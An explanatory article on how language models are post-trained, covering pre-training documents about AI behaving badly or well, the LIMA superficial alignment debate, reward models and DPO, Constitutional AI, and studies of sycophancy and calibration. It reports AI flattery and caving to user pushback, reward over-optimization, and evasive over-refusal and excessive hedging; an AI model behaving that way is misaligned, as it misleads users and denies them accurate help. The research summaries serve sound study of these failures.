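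| Training text | Bad choices in situations the added documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in situations that the added documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would choose badly 50% of the time, so the models trained on ordinary text and those trained on bad examples may both have had little preference either way.

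The benefit also remained after post-training. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after the same post-training.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. After training in mathematics and coding, the model still answered Tice and colleagues' questions somewhat better if it had seen the good examples. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples mostly led to similar results, which were at least as good as those without any added documents. When the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, the documents made no significant difference on average. OpenAI used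 only 340 million tokens and added them late, so using more text or adding it earlier might have a larger effect. So far, the large effect holds only for questions much like the documents.

Chosen text may be more useful for guiding later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they were meant to follow. Models given documents about different principles could then develop different values from the same fine-tuning examples. In both this study and that of Tice and colleagues, researchers decided what the documents should show and language models wrote them.

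### Human writing and human judgement

The evidence that models depend on people to write the text they learn from is much stronger than the evidence that they depend on people to judge which text is worth learning. Programs already do most of the judging, and extra computation can sometimes replace it. Human writing is harder to replace. Even the synthetic text that worked best for Kang and colleagues was a new version of existing pages.

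The text also holds far more information than the labels. Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents contain 36.5 trillion bytes. If a good model fails to predict about one bit per byte, the documents hold roughly 90 million times as much information as the labels for DataComp-LM's classifier could hold.

Human writing already contains human judgement. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, and a filter that looks for well-written text would not help. They searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to classify the results. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. A model can learn these facts without anyone checking its training text because most of the people who wrote about them got them right.

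## Example answers and how little they may need to add

After pre-training, developers usually begin turning a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. A small number of examples can change the model's behaviour so much that some researchers think the examples add almost nothing to what it knows.

### How a model learns from examples

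Each example has a prompt and an answer. People write some of the answers, and other models write many of the rest. The training software runs the model over an example, looks up the probability the model gave to each token of the answer, and adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) to raise those probabilities. Pre-training works the same way, but these examples are conversations, with markers that show who is speaking. The software also doesn't train the model to predict the prompt's tokens, because developers want it to write answers, not questions.

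Training reduces a quantity called the loss. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write it as an average over all the examples. For one example it is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log_2 \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *y*ₜ is its *t*-th token, and π is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The loss is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

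Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the example answer is "It is Canberra". A base model might give "It" a probability of one in sixteen, since another question could easily come next. It might then give "is" a probability of one in two and "Canberra" four in five. The three tokens add 4, 1 and 0.3 bits to the loss. About three-quarters of the loss comes from the first word, so the model mostly learns that an answer should follow the question and learns very little about geography.

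The number of examples varies widely. OpenAI's set for InstructGPT covered about 13,000 prompts. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, gives a million prompts as a rough industry norm in the Interconnects article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their fine-tuned versions to see where fine-tuning changes a model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. The two versions of the largest model processed text almost identically for the first 56 layers, with a similarity above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The similarity fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most near the end of the stack, where the model determines its next token.

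This pattern suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's wording and leaves its knowledge unchanged, but the layers that change most are not the most useful ones to train. Zhao and colleagues applied a light form of fine-tuning to different sets of layers and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 28% when they trained every layer and 37.5% when they trained only a block in the middle. Training only the top or bottom fifth of the layers gave worse results.

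### A thousand examples

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

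"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples and no ratings. The researchers took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote another 200 answers themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers were similar in style.

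Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained on ratings, in 65%. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative because Zhou and colleagues built both from the same LLaMA model. They trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples, but people still tended to prefer LIMA.

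Quantity alone made little difference in a smaller model too. ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers stayed flat as the number of Stack Exchange examples grew up to sixteenfold. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a single question and answer, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten longer conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of that from its pre-training text.

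The experiment has several weaknesses. People compared one answer from each model and chose the one they preferred, which is a poor test of whether the answers were right. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post about LIMA, objects that there were no results on standard benchmarks and that nobody had defined when a model counts as "sufficiently" tuned. Zhou and colleagues also chose the final version of the model by hand, judging the candidates on 50 extra prompts. They could not rely on the loss because LIMA's answers improved during training even as it got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers. They acknowledge that an unlucky sample can produce a weak answer, and that writing the training examples takes a lot of mental effort.

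### Comparing models token by token

If examples mainly teach style, a base model and its tuned version should disagree mostly about words that carry style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave a question to a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen.

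Across 1,000 prompts, the tuned model's token was also the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. When a question called for the name of a dog breed, for example, both models ranked "Chihuahua" first. The tokens outside the base model's top three, which Lin and colleagues call shifted, were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals and safety warnings. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model had only been fine-tuned on examples, gave similar results. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

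Counting tokens can understate a difference, though. Suppose the tuned model begins its reply with "I cannot" to a question that the base model, on its own, would have answered. Given those two words, the base model will probably continue the refusal too, so nearly all the later tokens count as unshifted even though the two models would have given opposite replies.

Lin and colleagues next tried to get the same effect without any training. Their method, URIAL, places a 1,011-token prompt before each new question. The prompt contains general instructions and three sample questions with friendly, well-organised answers. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety.

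| Base model | Average grade without examples | With the three-example prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models did better with the prompt than their tuned versions did without it. The style of the samples mattered a lot. With plainly written samples and no general instructions, the smaller Llama model averaged only 3.18. Some of this advantage comes from the grading, because scores for clarity and engagement depend on presentation. Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and work with tools may still require training.

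### Style levels off before skill does

Mathematics is a harder test for the hypothesis because its problems have right answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a Llama-3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. GPT-4o, given LIMA's own instructions for judges, chose the first model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the second's in 0.24%. This kind of judging can therefore miss a threefold difference in accuracy, which weakens LIMA's main evidence on tasks where an answer can be wrong.

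Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the number of examples for mathematics, coding, following instructions and multi-step questions. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* along a power law:

$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, *a* was 19.47 and *b* was 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. For coding, *b* was 23.43, and the same increase multiplies accuracy by only about 1.1. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because for mathematics it would exceed 100% after around 280,000 examples.

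GPT-4o also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes barely fell after the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples. The best mathematics results therefore needed more examples than style did. This doesn't settle whether the later examples built a new skill or made an existing one appear more often, since either would raise the score.

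A test of facts shows more clearly that fine-tuning can add knowledge, though the models still made many mistakes when using it. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after the model's pre-training data ended. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about them correctly, and 65% after fine-tuning on the events. The fine-tuning had included those same questions, so a better test is two-step questions, such as "Who is the father of the singer with the year's most-streamed song?" The model improved from 12% to 37% on these. A copy that had first practised multi-step questions on other subjects reached 55% after fine-tuning on the events.

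The content of the examples seems to matter much less when reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a small Olmo 2 model on GSM8K solutions that they had inserted errors into. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two answers was right.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Solved after fine-tuning | Solved after further training on checkable answers |
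|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Solutions that all contained errors | 13.80% | About 60% |
| Eight short, wrong sums in the right layout | Not given | 69.30% |
| None | – | 35.00% |

The eight short examples contained sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, so the model can't have learned arithmetic from them. It learned how to lay out a solution, and the later training rewarded the solutions that worked. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%. This odd result suggests that chance affects the outcome when there are so few examples. The model was also small and the problems easy. But the model did pick up the errors when it was trained by imitation alone, so a developer who stops after fine-tuning still needs correct examples.

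### Post-training as elicitation

Lambert thinks post-training draws out and strengthens useful behaviour already present in the base model. He compares the base model to the new chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the season with, and post-training to the aerodynamic improvements that then make the car much faster. In one of his own projects, a better post-training recipe raised a model's average test score from 35 to 48 with almost the same pre-training.

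This view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but Lambert rejects the word "superficial". He thinks *LIMA* had "some important intuitions right but for the wrong reasons", because Zhou and colleagues were studying chat, where style matters a lot. Post-training can also change how a model works through a problem, for example by getting it to reason at length before answering. Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills too, but he considers it safer to assume that pre-training has already exposed a model to a skill, since it is hard to show that a skill is entirely new.

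The rise from 35 to 48 shows how much performance can depend on post-training, but it would look the same if the recipe had taught the model something new.

### The length of the shortest program

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert both took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score, and Zhou and colleagues had never specified a score. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues replaced the vague terms with a quantity in bits:

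$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

*T* is a task, δ (delta) is a target score and θ is a model's weights. *P*θ is a computer program that can use the model, and len(*P*) is the program's length. If the task is school mathematics and the target is 90%, then *C* is the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of such problems with the model's help. Without the model, the program would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. The hypothesis is then that, for many complex tasks, access to a pre-trained model makes the shortest program short.

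No general procedure can find the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target sets an upper limit on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs in three ways and kept the best for each length.

| What the program contains | What happens when it runs | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt, with examples and sometimes an explanation of the task | The model reads the prompt before each question | Shortest programs, with modest gains |
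| Compressed training examples | The software fine-tunes the model on them | Medium lengths |
| A small set of extra weights, called an adapter | The software adds them to the model | Longest programs |

They used the model itself to compress the text, so text the model predicts well takes up little space. The compressed size of an example is the loss from the earlier formula, with the prompt's tokens included.

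Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Without help, all three base models solved less than 30% of GSM8K problems. A 545-byte program raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Most of that program is ordinary code for running the model, which leaves under 200 bytes for anything to do with mathematics. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of a photograph, raised the score to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

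Getting the best possible score from a base model took far more. The smaller Olmo model needed about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score in mathematics and about 3 megabytes in following instructions. SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes in mathematics, roughly the size of all its weights. The shortest program that would achieve this is probably much smaller, because the whole mathematics training set compresses to about 4 megabytes, and in principle a program could contain the set and repeat the training.

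After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (a little over a kilobyte) made hardly any difference. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training therefore provided much of what a long program would otherwise have had to provide. Part of the effect may be specific to these tests, because the developers of both model families included mathematics and instruction-following data in post-training.

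These results largely reconcile the two sides. A few hundred bytes of information can produce most of a model's improvement, and the rest can require thousands of times as much, as one would expect if accuracy rises slowly with the number of examples.

### Little information can take a lot of work

A model that needs only a few kilobytes from people may still depend on much more human work, because the measure counts only the finished program and leaves out the work of finding it. For mathematics, the programs drew on a collection of 395,000 solved problems, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings before they kept the best results.

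In a more extreme case, Morris and colleagues raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Twenty-six bytes can hold about 4 × 10⁶² different values, too many to try them all. To find a good one, they had the model attempt about 7,500 problems four times in each of three rounds, or some 90,000 attempts, and a program compared each answer with the right one. Someone also had to write the problems and their answers. The model had already been through post-training, so the 26 bytes added to its developers' earlier work.

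Fine-tuning on examples reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because an example doesn't show which of its parts matter. A worked solution contains a method along with names, phrasing and incidental details, and the model has to imitate all of them.

A short prompt can also rely on a lot of earlier human work. Lin and colleagues' prompt is about a page and a half long, but they modelled its sample answers on ChatGPT's style, which they think came from large amounts of human feedback, and adapted its general instructions from those for Llama-2-chat. Other people had already spent years finding out what users like.

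A short program can also contain new knowledge. The 100 news events that Raghavendra and colleagues collected might come to 15,000 characters, which would fit into two kilobytes at about one bit per character. Yet the base model had no way of knowing most of them. Researchers have to look at what a short program contains to find out whether it elicits an ability or adds one.

A short program does show that most of the information needed for the task was already in the model. Fewer than 200 bytes of examples or instructions can't contain a method for solving thousands of different word problems. With random weights instead of pre-trained ones, the smaller Olmo model never got above 1.1% in mathematics, however long the program. So when a base model starts to solve such problems after a few examples, the competence came from pre-training rather than from the people who wrote the examples, and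 much of it came from text that other people had written.

### What the hypothesis now claims

The 2026 version of the hypothesis is that pre-trained models can do well on many complex tasks with the help of short programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no maximum program length or minimum score, so superficiality is a matter of degree. The evidence supports the claim well for school mathematics, translation and following instructions, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Whether it holds for tasks that take an expert days is still an open question, since none of these experiments tested them.

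The revised hypothesis is compatible with large gains from post-training, and even with post-training teaching the model new facts. It also doesn't imply that 1,000 examples are enough for a product. LIMA gave safe replies to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* argues that a small set of good answers could never rule out bad behaviour, because a deceptive writer could have produced the same answers. A simpler possible explanation for LIMA's failures is that only 13 of its 1,000 examples showed how to turn down a request. Task complexity depends only on the average score, which would hide such failures if malicious prompts were rare.

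## Training on ratings, and what it does to reliability

Training on ratings gives a model information about which of its own answers are bad, which it doesn't get from imitating good examples in fine-tuning. Rating answers can also be easier for people than writing examples, since many people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either one. But raters choose the answer they prefer, and sometimes that answer is wrong.

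### From comparisons to rewards

Training on ratings usually starts with a model that has already learned from example answers. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the best one or ranks them all. Training needs scores for far more answers than people could rate, so developers use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters would choose. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the reward model outputs one number, the reward *R*.

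The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, is a popular way to turn rewards into predicted choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Under this formula, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 5 has a 99.3% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the reward only if it affects what raters choose.

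### How rewards change a model

Next, the software samples answers from the language model, gets a reward for each and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. As described earlier, the usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, *p*₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of this training:

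$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, we divide by the total over all answers, *Z*(*x*). A line of algebra shows why this is the best possible distribution. For any other distribution π, with natural logarithms throughout,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals *q*.

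Suppose a model answers a question carefully 1% of the time and sloppily 50% of the time, and the careful answer's reward is 5 higher than every other answer's. With β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of careful answers to all others by e⁵, or about 148.

| Answer | Probability before | Multiplied by | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 148 | 60% |
| Sloppy | 50% | 1 | 20% |
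| All others | 49% | 1 | 20% |

The careful answer started out 50 times less likely than the sloppy one and is now about three times as likely. The model has moved about three bits. With β = 5, training would have multiplied the careful answer's odds by only 2.7, leaving the sloppy answer 18 times as likely.

The formula can only multiply probabilities the model already has. With the same reward, a one-in-a-billion answer would rise to about one in seven million, so users would almost never see it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as redistributing probability within the starting model's distribution. In practice, the software also can't reward an answer that the model never produces during training.

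Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula then contains only the language model's own probabilities, which the software can adjust directly to fit the raters' choices. This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same comparisons but requires no sampling during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it worked at least as well as the longer procedure.

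*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used a penalty for diverging from the starting model to limit over-optimization, which happens when a model finds answers that score well without being good. The penalty doesn't make the reward model more accurate, however. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty raised the predicted reward for a given amount of divergence, but not the true reward.

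### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the classic example of training on ratings. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings then scored the language model's answers to another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels. For the largest model, this final stage took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

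Ouyang and colleagues tested their trained models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included some examples. A separate group of raters who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences.

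The small model can't have held more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size. Raters preferred its answers because they followed instructions better. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. Training on ratings also lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text back in, but their model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and on two of the reading tests.

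Other results show a gain in reliability. When the prompt contained all the information needed, as in summarization, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the summary with the original text.

The ratings were also noisy. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of raters it hadn't been trained on 70% of the time, so it predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have.

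### Written principles in place of ratings

If a model can predict what raters would say, it may be able to do the rating itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried this for harmful content. They wrote 16 principles and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Researchers then had it criticise each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In one example, the model's first answer helps a user break into a neighbour's wifi, and its revision advises against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions.

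In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose between them. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this second model gave to the two answers became the ratings, and the rest of the training went ahead as usual.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human ratings of harm. It was also much less evasive. Bai and colleagues attribute their earlier assistant's evasiveness to the fact that raters were asked only to choose the more harmless answer, which favoured replies like "I can't answer that".

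People still did a lot of the work:

| Ingredient | Source |
|---|---|
| 16 principles and sample ratings | People |
| 42,496 prompts designed to elicit harm | People |
| 140,335 more prompts of this kind | A model |
| 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness | A model |
| 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | People |
| 18,409 comparisons to test the results | People |

If each of the 16 principles is 200 characters long, together they contain about 400 bytes of information, at one bit per character. That is too little to define "wise" or "ethical", so the model's grasp of these words must come mainly from its earlier training. Using principles greatly reduces the rating people have to do, but any mistake in how the model applies one affects thousands of ratings. When Bai and colleagues trained the assistant for too long, it added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of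 its replies to harmful prompts.

Some developers who publish their methods have since dropped human comparisons from this stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which uses DPO to train on about 260,000 pairs of answers. For 125,000 pairs, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters writes the "preferred" answer and one with 0.6 billion writes the "rejected" answer, and neither answer is judged. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judges answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are synthetic multi-turn conversations.

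The first group is based on the idea that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is excellent. Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve on Olmo 2's data by using better models to write the answers, but this didn't help. They got better results by widening the gap in quality between the two answers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses pairs of the same kind from Olmo 3. Its first attempt made the model less accurate, and the training improved the answers only after two other adjustments were turned off during this stage.

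Human ratings may still influence these models indirectly, through the earlier post-training of Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. Companies such as OpenAI also still pay contractors to compare answers. The open recipes show that a developer can now complete this stage without collecting new human ratings, provided someone else has already built a good model.

### Do raters like flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

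These models are now old, and the result alone doesn't show that ratings were the cause. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the features of 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of ratings, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

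In a larger test published in October 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right. They used a model to judge the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 sample cases. The table gives the chance that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

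| Collection | Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, as if they had made the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only weakly prefer responses that agree with the user, and much of this preference appears where the user is right. But when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena visitors clearly preferred agreement, while Community Alignment annotators did not. So the choice of raters and their instructions seem to matter a lot, although the prompts also differed between the collections.

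### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the notation used here, the reweighting formula implies

$$\frac{q(\text{agree})}{q(\text{correct})}=\frac{p_0(\text{agree})}{p_0(\text{correct})}\times\frac{\text{average of }e^{R/\beta}\text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of }e^{R/\beta}\text{ over correcting answers}}$$

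where "correct" means that the answer corrects the user's false belief. Suppose a model goes along with some false belief 10% of the time, and that agreeing answers get a reward 1 higher than corrections. With β = 0.5, training raises the rate to 45%. If the model had agreed only one time in a thousand, the rate would still be below 1%. A model that is already sure of the facts is therefore much less vulnerable.

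Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. The agreeing answers averaged a higher score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made flattery more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So the same training can reduce flattery where the reward model scores correct answers higher and increase it elsewhere.

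They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the increase: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be 1. They haven't tested this correction in training, and it requires a way to detect when a user is wrong.

The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the model as "excessively flattering to the point of unreliability". OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users had responded well in early tests, as one would expect if they enjoyed the flattery.

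Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Users who clicked to rate GPT-4o's replies were judging answers to their own prompts, as were voters in Chatbot Arena. If Shapira and colleagues are right, using independent raters should reduce the bias, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of rater on the same prompts.

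### Flattery without human raters

Replacing people with models doesn't solve the problem by itself. Blank and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 exam questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% of the time after it.

No rater had rewarded the model for giving in when challenged. Only 11 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for an update to something the model had missed. The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. The large Qwen3 model gives in to a challenge 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains on the difference between the two, so it strengthens whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including its tendency to give in. When Blank and colleagues trained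 only on pairs from these two models, the rate of giving in was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

Removing up to 60,000 pairs to filter out bad examples had little effect, because there were hardly any to find. Choosing different models worked better. Pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged caused a much smaller increase in the behaviour, and a similar recipe for another model, Tülu 3, slightly reduced it.

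Written instructions for an AI judge can also have side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The effect is modest, given that they had picked the values to produce it. Values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

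Training a model to sound warm may itself make it less reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable...*, trained five models to answer more warmly. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as medical questions, and were more likely to confirm a false belief when the user sounded sad. The training used example answers and no ratings, so the study shows what can happen if raters reward warmth, but doesn't measure how much they do. OpenAI told its contractors to favour warmth but mark down flattery, which is sensible if they can tell the two apart.

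### Confidence and variety

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Base models are often well calibrated because text prediction rewards accurate probabilities. Training on ratings instead rewards answers that get high ratings.

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and a reward model scores A higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the reweighting formula raises A's probability to about 95%. This adds no information about the question, so answers like A are still right only 70% of the time, and the model is now overconfident. GPT-4's calibration also worsened during post-training. According to OpenAI's technical report (2023), the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The report doesn't separate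 the effect of ratings from that of the other post-training.

Developers could respond by rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model's answer has probability *c* of being right, answering earns 4*c* − 3 points on average, so the model should answer only when *c* is above 75%. Without the penalty for wrong answers, it should always guess.

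Ratings are a clumsier way to teach a model when to express uncertainty. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to reward humility about what the model knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made it hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Raters can tell that an answer sounds modest, but they usually can't tell whether the modesty is justified. A scoring rule can take that into account, but only for questions with known answers.

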